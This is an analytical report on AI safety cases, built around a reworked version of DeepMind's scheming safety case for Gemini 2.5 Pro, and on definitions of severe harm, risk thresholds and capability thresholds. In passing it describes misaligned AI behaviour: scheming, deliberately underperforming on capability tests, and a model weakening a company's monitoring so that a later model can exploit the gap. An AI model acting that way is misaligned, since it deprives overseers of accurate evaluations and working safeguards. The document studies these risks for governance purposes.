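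An expiry date would be useful but not sufficient. While the safety case is in force, the developer is trying to make its models better at planning, understanding what other people believe and recognising their own situation. These abilities make a product more useful but also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to list the events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in measured capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.

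### DeepMind's top-level claim, rewritten

The reviewers pointed out that someone who read only C1, DeepMind's top-level claim, might think it covered misuse and AI research, which DeepMind's framework treats as separate risks. The version below is an illustration with invented dates and an invented attached list. Its harm figures are adapted from the ones the reviewers adopted.

- **C.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google DeepMind uses it internally, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
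- **S.** Between 1 June and 30 September 2025, version 03-25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the users, tools, memory and oversight on the attached list, could not use scheming to cause a single incident with more than 100 deaths, 1,000 casualties or $1 billion in losses.
- **W1.** Every kind of severe harm would take the form of deaths, casualties or financial losses in a single incident.
- **W2.** No incident below all three figures is severe for the purposes of this decision.
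- **W3.** The system in use matches the attached list.
- **W4.** In this deployment, the model could cause severe harm only by scheming.
- **W5.** Google DeepMind will rely on this safety case only between the two dates, and will stop sooner if one of the listed events occurs.

Suppose that *C* is false and the model could cause severe harm. W1 and W2 imply that the harm would be a single incident above at least one of the figures. W4 implies that the model would have to cause it by scheming, and W3 and W5 imply that it would do so with the listed setup and between the two dates. But *S* rules that out, so *C* must be true. The reasoning fails if any side claim is missing. Without W5, for example, the incident could happen in November.

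| Side claim | Evidence that would support it | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| W1: kinds of harm | A broad list of possible harms, checked against the definition by outside experts | A severe harm that builds up over hundreds of small incidents |
| W2: cut-off | A reasoned decision by the body responsible for the company's risk tolerance | A law that sets a lower figure |
| W3: system and deployment | Configuration records, access logs and tests of the barriers around the model | A team that connects an unlisted tool |
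| W4: cause | An analysis of other routes to severe harm, with tests of whether oversight blocks them | One credible route that involves no scheming |
| W5: period | An automatic expiry date and monitoring for the listed events | An update that nobody reports |

W4 is the hardest to support. DeepMind apparently relied on oversight to rule out other causes, but the diagram does not state that assumption, so no evidence is attached to it. The reviewers' analysis counts against it, because they thought ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment. They also described how staff who depended too heavily on AI might let safeguards weaken, leaving gaps for a later model to exploit.

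Unless DeepMind can support W4, it should narrow *C* to severe harm caused by scheming. The argument would then no longer need W4, and *C* would cover roughly what the evidence covers. The board would also know that it needed separate safety cases for misuse, mistakes and other causes before concluding that the model was safe to use.

Barrett and colleagues also call the words "even if misaligned" untestable. The rewritten subclaim partly avoids this problem because it is about the model's ability. Testers can instruct a model to act stealthily without knowing its aims, although the result means little if the model deliberately underperforms.

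### Putting numbers on the step

Bloomfield and Rushby give two ways to calculate confidence in *C* from confidence in the claims below it. The product formula multiplies them. For *k* side claims, it is

P(*C*) ≈ P(*S*) × P(*W*1) × … × P(*Wk*).

The sum of doubts is more cautious. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the doubt about *C* is at most the total of the doubts below it. This gives

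P(*C*) ≥ P(*S*) + P(*W*1) + … + P(*Wk*) − *k*,

which extends the *p* + *q* − 1 rule from the percentile example to more than two statements.

Suppose records settle W3 and W5 beyond reasonable doubt, and a reviewer is 95% confident in *S* and 90% confident in each of W1, W2 and W4. Multiplying her confidences gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.69. Adding her doubts instead gives 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.35, which leaves 0.65. If she were 90% confident in each of the five side claims, the first method would give 0.56 and the second 0.45. A reader who saw only the test results might have assumed 95%.

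More testing would not help much, because even if *S* were certain, the product with three side claims at 90% would be only 0.73. Raising one side claim from 90% to 99% would bring the product to 0.76 with no new tests and no change in *S*.

The product formula assumes the claims are independent. If they are not, the chance that *W* and *S* are both true is P(*W*) × P(*S* given *W*). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that reviewers usually assess *S* as though the rest of the safety case were true, so the probability reviewers assign to *S* is already conditional. That is plausible for a single side claim, but several side claims can fail for the same reason. For example, a careless risk analysis could overlook both a kind of harm and a route to it, which would undermine both W1 and W4.

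Summing the doubts doesn't require assuming that the claims are independent. In the example, the chance that all four claims are true is at least 0.65 and at most 0.90, which it reaches only if the doubts overlap completely. Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to fall between the results of their two formulas, here 0.65 and 0.69, but the true figure could be well above that range if the doubts overlap. *C* could be true even if a side claim is false, because a failed argument does not make its conclusion false.

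In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use. Both give lower figures as an argument grows, largely regardless of how its parts are related. In an example from their earlier work, every step has three subclaims and a side claim, and confidence in each claim at the bottom is 0.99. The product falls to 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and 0.07 after four.

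The new method accounts for how the subclaims work together. If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, one at 95% and the other at 90%, the method multiplies the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. It then multiplies that result by the reviewer's confidence in the side claim that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is only 90%, the total drops to about 89.5%. For a step with a single subclaim, such as a concretion step, the new formula is the old product with an optional factor for the strength of the inference. In the report's example, 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.9 for the side claim and 0.95 for the inference give 0.684.

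The product is also exact when each claim's probability assumes the earlier claims are true. The report applies this to a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week, which depends on detecting a new kind of cyberattack, then revising the safety case, then removing the system. Earlier researchers had put the probabilities of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Their product is about 22%, while the sum-of-doubts method gives zero. The 0.69 in the Gemini example is also exact if each of the reviewer's probabilities assumes the earlier claims are true, so that the 90% for W2, for example, assumes W1.

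These calculations are only for arguments that have already passed a logical review. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4% under one published method. With the product rule, that confidence would fall from 76.5% to 0.009%, though Bloomfield and Rushby say they would have rejected such an argument before calculating anything. The inputs are still personal judgements, so the numbers are most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument.

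### Whether ordinary language can support a deduction

Requiring *W* and *S* to entail *C* may seem unrealistic for claims written in English, because words have imprecise meanings and nobody can be certain of premises about an AI system. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize treating everyday arguments like proofs, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the label "with pride".

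Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a deduction can be valid even if its premises are uncertain. If the premises are only plausible, then so is the conclusion. They reject any step whose premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. They reason that such a step is either a fallacy or is missing some premise *M* for which *W* ∧ *M* ∧ *S* would entail *C*, and nobody can check *M* until it is stated. They allow exceptions where a complete step is impossible, and *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells authors to flag these and take special care with them.

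A useful side claim must be something that a person could investigate separately, as W3 can be investigated by looking at access logs. The side claim "if *S* is true, then *C* is true" would satisfy the rule and make the step a valid deduction, but reviewers would know no more than before. The objection is right that W1 and W2 will always involve judgement. Writing them down does not reduce the uncertainty, but it lets a critic say which judgement she disputes.

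Vague wording also lets a term change meaning between steps of an argument, as with "top". Bloomfield and Rushby have seen many safety arguments that use terms inconsistently, and were exploring whether language models could rewrite claims more uniformly.

### Definitions that are too narrow

A developer could also define severe harm so narrowly that the claim is true but useless. If the term covered only the extinction of humanity within a day, *S* would be easy to defend for almost any current model. A side claim exposes this problem if the general claim stays fixed, because the developer would have to assert in W1 and W2 that nothing short of extinction within a day is severe, which no board would accept.

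The side claim offers no protection if the developer also narrows *C*. For example, "The model could not cause extinction within a day" follows from *S* without the side claim, so the argument is valid, but it doesn't answer the board's question. Even the reasonable change from "severe harm" to "severe harm by scheming" leaves some risks to other safety cases, which may not exist.

For this reason, whoever makes the decision should write the top-level claim, or at least approve it before the developer collects evidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask which decision a safety case supports, which part of the overall risk it covers and how it fits with other safety cases. A developer who narrows the claim after seeing the results should have to say which harms the new wording leaves out and where else they are addressed.

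## What counts as "severe harm"

Published definitions of severe harm vary widely, so a board cannot simply copy a standard one. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's policy sets it at thousands of people dead or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. DeepMind has declined to set a threshold, on the grounds that society should set it. The choice affects how much a developer has to prove, because causing $1 billion of damage may take much less skill than causing $300 billion.

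### The choices behind a definition

Most definitions count deaths, injuries and financial losses, since these have ready-made units. DeepMind's paper on Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gives persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence as examples of severe harm, as Barrett and colleagues point out in their review. Those are things a model might do, and the results of each can be trivial or terrible. Persuasion, for example, can sell a household product or swing an election. A definition should name the result, or at least an event close to it. Naming an event helps when nobody can predict the final toll, and severity scales can use events such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

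The author then has to choose a threshold and decide how to combine different kinds of harm. If the threshold is 100 deaths, 1,000 casualties or $1 billion in losses, an incident with 90 deaths, 900 injuries and $900 million in losses falls below it on all three measures, though most people would think it worse than a $1.1 billion loss in which nobody was hurt. Converting every harm to a common unit, such as dollars, would solve this. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million when weighing safety measures against their cost. At that value, the 90 deaths alone come to almost $1.2 billion. A board that refuses to put a price on lives can instead lower the threshold for each kind of harm.

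A limit on single incidents is easier to check than a running total, but with software it can be hard to say where one incident ends. Suppose an AI coding agent puts the same security flaw into the products of 10,000 companies, and over two years thieves use it to steal $200,000 from each. That could count as 10,000 small incidents or as one incident costing $2 billion. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), describes how a fault in one robot can cascade until its whole group fails. Grouping harms by their common cause therefore suits AI better than grouping them by time and place.

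A definition of severe harm must also specify how much of the harm the model has to cause. A narrow definition covers only harm the model does by itself, while a wide one also covers harm people do with its help. Even a scheming model usually needs people, such as an engineer who approves its sabotaged code. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor" pathways, which make attribution harder. For example, one model might weaken a company's monitoring, and its successor might exploit the gap months later. A definition that attributes harm only to the model that took the last step would leave out the first model's contribution.

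Damage done during the four months that DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover could surface much later. A definition of severe harm should state whether the harm itself has to occur within the period covered or only the action that leads to it.

Finally, some definitions compare the outcome with what would have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes every rival model, each new release adds almost nothing even while the industry as a whole adds a great deal, a problem that a fixed baseline avoids.

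### Definitions in use

DeepMind's definition comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, a month before the Gemini safety case. They define severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leave the threshold open. They exclude any harm that happens regularly, so a fatal crash of a self-driving car is not severe, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. They include existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity. The definition doesn't settle the cases in between that a board is likely to argue about, such as a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week. The regularity test also has the odd consequence that billion-dollar cyberattacks would stop being severe if they became common.

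Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way without frontier AI (for example, with tools available in 2021). The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

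California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a listed crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the Californian wording closely.

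The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the European market, due to a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no numerical threshold for harm. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

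The Chinese framework grades the application more than the harm. TC260 would sort risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then match safeguards to the grade. A regulator can assess all three before anything goes wrong, which helps in sorting thousands of products, but they do not specify which outcomes a safety case should rule out. The 2025 version of the framework had five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A draft national standard that TC260 released in July 2026 comes closer to grading outcomes. According to China Briefing, it sets five grades based on both the probability and the severity of a risk, and an application takes the strictest grade that applies to it.

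Two older scales come from outside AI. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats such as terrorism and sabotage, uses a scale with several levels of harm, including "severe". The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories for accidents involving equipment such as aircraft and weapons, the worst being "catastrophic".

| Source and term | Kinds of harm | Size | Other conditions |
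|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, "severe harm" | Significant harm to humanity | Left open | Not a harm that happens regularly |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | For tracked risks: net new, and immediate or irremediable |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Death, serious injury, property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | One of three listed kinds of conduct by the model |
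| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | "Significant impact", with no figure | Specific to high-impact capabilities; able to spread at scale |
| TC260, risk grades | Public rights and interests, national security, human survival | Graded by setting, intelligence and scale of use | Safeguards matched to the grade |
| UK protective-security scale, "severe" | Death, casualties, economic impact | 101–1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds, in one incident | None specific to AI |
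| MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" | Death, permanent total disability, environmental damage, monetary loss | One death or $10 million | Environmental damage must be significant and irreversible |

Financial thresholds for severe harm range from $10 million to hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because the definitions serve different purposes. An engineer designing one aircraft needs a category that includes the loss of that aircraft. OpenAI needs to decide which few risks deserve its most expensive safeguards. A developer who borrows a figure should therefore check what decision it was meant to support.

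The ratio between lives and money also varies between definitions. If a life is valued at $13 million, SB 53's threshold of 50 people is equivalent to $650 million, not far below its financial threshold of $1 billion. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 5,000 people, that is equivalent to $65 billion, well below its financial threshold of hundreds of billions. OpenAI's definition is therefore much harder to meet through financial loss than through deaths.

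### The reviewers' own definition

In the main text of their review, Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, all from a single incident.

Read literally, this wording excludes an incident with 2,000 deaths. The reviewers cannot have meant that, and their appendix gives "greater than 100 fatalities" instead. The upper limit evidently came from the British scale, where it separates one level from the next. A definition of the least harm that counts as severe should have only a lower limit.

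Their other source was the RAISE Act, which they summarise as covering death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Those figures match the amended law. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different term, "critical harm", and set the threshold at 100 people. The reviewers attribute the act to New York City, though it is a state law, and their summary omits the conditions on what the model must have done.

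Those conditions make the law narrower than the summary suggests, but the reviewers' definition is narrower on casualties. An AI-assisted attack that seriously injured 500 people and killed nobody would reach ten times the legal threshold but fall short of the reviewers' "thousands of casualties". The reviewers' definition is broader on financial harm, because it counts any economic loss and the law counts only property. A developer who shows that a model could not cause severe harm in the reviewers' sense has therefore not shown that it poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, or vice versa.

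The definition also fits poorly with the rest of the review. Barrett and colleagues' list of severe consequences that an internally deployed model might have includes manipulating "high-leverage communications" and disabling AI safety mechanisms. Neither would necessarily kill anyone or cost $1 billion. Switching off a monitoring system, for example, might cause no damage until another model took advantage of it.

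### Five hard cases

The table below applies three of the definitions to five cases. Three of the cases are historical, altered so that an AI model did what people or ordinary software actually did. The other two are hypothetical.

| Case | Reviewers | SB 53 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Severe | Probably outside | Too small |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Too small | Too small | Too small |
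| Société Générale, 2008 | Severe | Unclear | Too small |
| 3,000 extra road deaths in a year | Outside: no single incident | Outside: no single incident | Severe |
| A stolen election, with no deaths | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The reviewers' figure of at least $2 billion for British losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from an article whose headline gives an estimate of up to £2.3 billion by the risk-modelling firm Kovrr. Half the reviewers' figure would still reach their $1 billion threshold, even without counting losses in other countries. For the outage to count under OpenAI's definition, worldwide losses would have had to be about a hundred times the British figure. Under SB 53, much of the cost might not count because it was lost business, which may not be damage to property. The law also wouldn't cover a model that sent out a faulty update by mistake, because the model would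 not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control. SB 53 therefore seems to leave out a plausible kind of large AI accident, in which a trusted system makes a mistake.

Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million was too small to meet the reviewers' definition, but it could still count as a near miss. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, and at that rate its losses would have passed $1 billion in another 53 minutes. The severity of the harm depended largely on how quickly someone stopped it.

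Koessler and colleagues distinguish business risks, which fall on the company, from societal risks, which fall on everyone else. Knight's shareholders bore most of its loss, and much of the money went to traders on the other side of its orders. Under a definition that doesn't specify whose losses count, a transfer between traders is as severe as the destruction of a factory of the same value.

The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in January 2008, when it closed unauthorised positions that the trader Jérôme Kerviel had hidden behind fictitious trades. This loss was also largely a transfer, but it was far above $1 billion and large enough to threaten a major bank. Kerviel had concealed his trading for more than a year, so the loss counts as a single incident only if the definition groups harms by their cause. If a model did the same, it might count as evading its user's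 control under SB 53, but a court would have to decide whether a trading loss is a loss of property. The case would be a better example for the reviewers than Knight Capital because the loss was large enough and Kerviel deliberately deceived his employer.

Many small harms can together exceed any of these thresholds. Suppose an update to self-driving software causes 3,000 extra deaths in a year, spread over thousands of ordinary crashes. SB 53 and the reviewers' definition do not cover these crashes, because none comes near 50 deaths. DeepMind's definition explicitly excludes each one, because fatal crashes happen regularly. Only OpenAI's definition covers the total, because it has no single-incident condition, although its thresholds are otherwise the highest of the three. A developer could cover such harms by adding a second threshold, such as 1,000 deaths in a year from the same cause.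 Someone would then have to look for small increases in common harms, which are harder to detect than an explosion.

These three definitions handle political harm worst. A model that secretly manipulated enough voters to change the result of a national election might kill nobody and damage no property. The EU's list of risks would cover this under harmful manipulation, as would METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy based mainly on a draft of the European code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on harmful manipulation, separate from the figures in the Preparedness Framework. The Chinese draft standard has a category for effects on cognition. All of these name a kind of harm, but that does not settle how much manipulation counts as severe.

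One option is to list political events that count as severe regardless of deaths or financial losses. "The model changed the result of a national election" describes the right outcome, but investigators could rarely prove it. "The model covertly tried to influence more than a million voters" is easier to check, but it would also count some failed attempts as severe harm.

### Severity and acceptable risk

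A board that has defined severe harm must still decide how much risk of it to accept. A risk threshold specifies the size of a harm and its highest acceptable likelihood. Koessler and colleagues collect examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

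The US military standard rates a hazard's severity and probability separately, then combines them in a table to give a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is a "high" risk if it is likely to happen at some point in the life of the equipment, a "serious" risk if it is unlikely but possible, and only a "medium" risk if its probability is below one in a million. An accident that would kill the crew is catastrophic in all three cases.

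DeepMind's safety case sets no risk threshold, so a reviewer cannot say whether "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm is good enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is capable of severe harm, and a 1% chance that a capable model would cause such harm during the four months of deployment. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which would be acceptable under a threshold of 1 in 1,000 but not under one of 1 in 10,000.

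The unit also has to be clear. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years on average and still meet the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour, so a developer could set its limit per model, per year or per deployment. If 20 developers each accepted a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of severe harm, and the risks were independent, the public would face a 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%, chance of at least one such event in ten years, which is more than any single developer had accepted.

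Some proposals combine severity and probability into one number, expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm and fixing the response to each category in advance. A yearly 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths and a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to one expected death a year. Many people would want more protection against the larger disaster, since a society can recover from some losses more easily than from others. A regulator who agrees can set a stricter limit for larger harms than expected harm alone would suggest.

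European guidance says companies should set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, justify them and add a safety margin for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Company documents often don't distinguish how large a harm would be from how likely it is. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, aims to address "severe risks", but a risk might be severe because the harm would be enormous or because a smaller harm is very likely, and the two call for different evidence.

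The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, and add that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. But they think a limit chosen beforehand makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model turns out to pose. In 2024, they recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly as a basis for capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the steps from a capability to the harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way when they decide which safety measures a plant needs.

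This is sensible as long as the estimates remain poor, but the definition of severe harm is no less important, because a risk model that starts from the wrong harm will produce a threshold for the wrong capability. If the definition leaves out election manipulation, for example, anyone working backwards from it will find no reason to test for persuasion.

### Who should set the line

For harms between everyday accidents and human extinction, Shah and colleagues write that severity "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide". They leave the decision to society, guided by its collective tolerance for risk and its understanding of harm. This makes sense because the people who would suffer the harm are mostly outside the company, while the company gets much of the benefit of releasing the model.

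Barrett and colleagues reply that society has not reached a consensus, so DeepMind must state what scale of harm its safety case covers. DeepMind can leave society to decide what is severe and still write "this safety case covers incidents with more than 100 deaths". Readers who would set the threshold at 50 deaths then know that the case doesn't cover everything they consider severe. Leaving the threshold open doesn't really leave the decision to society, because the company still deploys the model based on some threshold that nobody else can see.

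A developer who does not know how much harm society would consider severe can choose the lowest plausible cut-off for each kind of harm. A model that could not cause 50 deaths could not cause 5,000 either, so a safety case with a low cut-off also satisfies anyone who prefers a higher one, though it is harder to make.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Regulators can consult the public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in the 1980s, and they can protect people whom a simple total of harm would overlook. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Only a regulator or legislature can address the combined risk when 20 developers each accept a small one.

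Governments have so far done part of this job. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, they said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, while 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for risks that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. California's legislature has since defined how large a harm counts as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable, and the law's phrase "foreseeable and material" could mean almost anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to design appropriate risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check the companies' claims. It describes the New York law and a similar one in Illinois as inspired by this approach. In these states, elected politicians decide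 how severe a harm must be to count, but companies still largely decide how much risk of it is acceptable.

China leaves more to its standards bodies and sector regulators. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the 2025 version of the framework as non-binding and its grading system as fairly high-level, with regulators in each sector expected to adapt it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the 2026 version is not compulsory either, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they assess companies. A hospital regulator and a financial regulator could therefore set different thresholds for severe harm. That makes sense for products built for one sector, but a general-purpose model used in both would need a safety case that meets the stricter threshold.

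Even where a law sets the figure, someone inside the company has to accept the remaining risk. In the American military, a larger risk must be accepted by a more senior person. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one has to go to the official in charge of acquisition for the whole service. An AI developer could adopt the same rule without waiting for legislation, so that the engineers who built a model never decide alone that a possible catastrophe is unlikely enough to accept.

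## What a capability threshold has to specify

A company can set a capability threshold by working backwards from an acceptable risk. The threshold is the level of model ability at which the company will require stronger safeguards or a different safety argument. Most published thresholds are only a sentence or two long. Testers can apply a threshold only if it specifies who gets the model's help, with what task, using which tools, how much the model must improve on what baseline, and how reliably. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons specifies who gets help and with what task, but leaves the rest almost entirely open. Later versions of its policy filled some of the gaps, but in November 2026 informed readers still disagreed about whether the company had crossed one of its thresholds.

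### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it without knowing what the model can do. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let later models do more with the same amount, and a model can gain abilities after training when developers connect it to new tools.

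Anthropic has used compute mainly to decide when to test. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company had to run a full assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of improvements made after training. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

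A capability threshold is closer to the harm but takes far more work to apply, because someone has to find out what the model can do. Regulators now expect developers to have capability thresholds despite the extra work. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, quotes the relevant rules in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

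### The parts of a threshold sentence

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

| Part | Anthropic's 2025 wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Size of the group, budget, time |
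| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Which weapon, and how much harm it could do |
| Tools | None given | Whether safeguards are on, and whether the model can search the web or run software |
| Comparison | None given | Help compared with a textbook, a search engine or another model |
| Amount | "Significantly" | The unit and the number |
| Reliability | None given | Whether one success in 100 attempts is enough |

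The sentence defines the task as making or getting a weapon and also deploying it, so a model that only explains how a pathogen spreads does not cross the threshold. The sentence does not specify reliability, and this omission matters more for a long task like this than for a short one. If a project has five steps and a group with the model's help succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole project only 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of the time. Testers could disagree about whether that rate shows significant help or failure.

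A threshold has to specify who the model helps, because the same help can put a model at different risk levels depending on who receives it. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model as "high" risk if it gives a meaningful boost to someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon. It rates the model as "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person trying to do the same.

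Magic, a company that builds coding models, specifies more parts of its threshold than most companies do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) lists Magic's threshold for cyberattacks alongside those of its competitors. One condition is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Another is that the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, for example in finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Magic gives numbers for the time, the computing budget and the cost reduction, but not for the probability of success.

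Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative while allowing for uncertainty, and they criticise the industry's thresholds because they typically aren't based on specific threat models. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit for the top of their cyber template because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a developer can decline to quantify the overall risk of a catastrophe, as Goemans and colleagues did, and still specify how many months, how much money and how many attempts its testers should allow.

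### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift over a stated alternative can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model raises the success rate at an easy task from 40% to 80%, and another raises the success rate at a hard task from 1% to 5%. The second model has the larger ratio, 5 versus 2. But if 1,000 people attempted each task, the first model would produce 400 extra successes and the second only 40. Only the second model would meet a threshold of "at least threefold uplift."

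The alternative, or baseline, varies between companies. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for weapons counts harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI's compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Amazon looks for a material improvement over "other publicly available research or tools", which presumably include any rival models available to the public at the time.

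If uplift is measured against the tools already on the market, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. Suppose that a certain kind of attacker succeeds 10% of the time with 2021 tools, and that each new model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3 over the last one. A company that approves any release with an uplift below 1.5 will approve all of them, and after five releases the attacker will succeed 37% of the time. If the baseline were fixed at 2021 tools, the second model would exceed the limit, with an uplift of 1.69.

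A moving baseline is defensible because withholding a model may prevent very little harm if an equally capable rival is already available. Anthropic partly accepts this argument in its 2026 policy, which treats the total risk from all developers as what matters to society. But the policy also requires the company to assess in its risk reports the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if rivals pose it too. It makes sense to use both baselines, because the moving one measures only the effect of one release, and a fixed one is needed to measure how dangerous the situation has become.

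Fixed baselines get harder to use as they age. Testers in 2026 can't easily recreate 2021 conditions for a control group, because search engines now include AI answers and many volunteers have learned to work with chatbots. The testers have to restrict what the group can see or rely on results from older experiments, and either choice can change the measured uplift.

### Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research

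| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds; separately, replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | High: help novices create known threats. Critical: let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the work without people | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
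| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: do so against many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| AI research | Replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of progress | "AI self-improvement", graded high or critical | Separate levels for automating research and for accelerating it |

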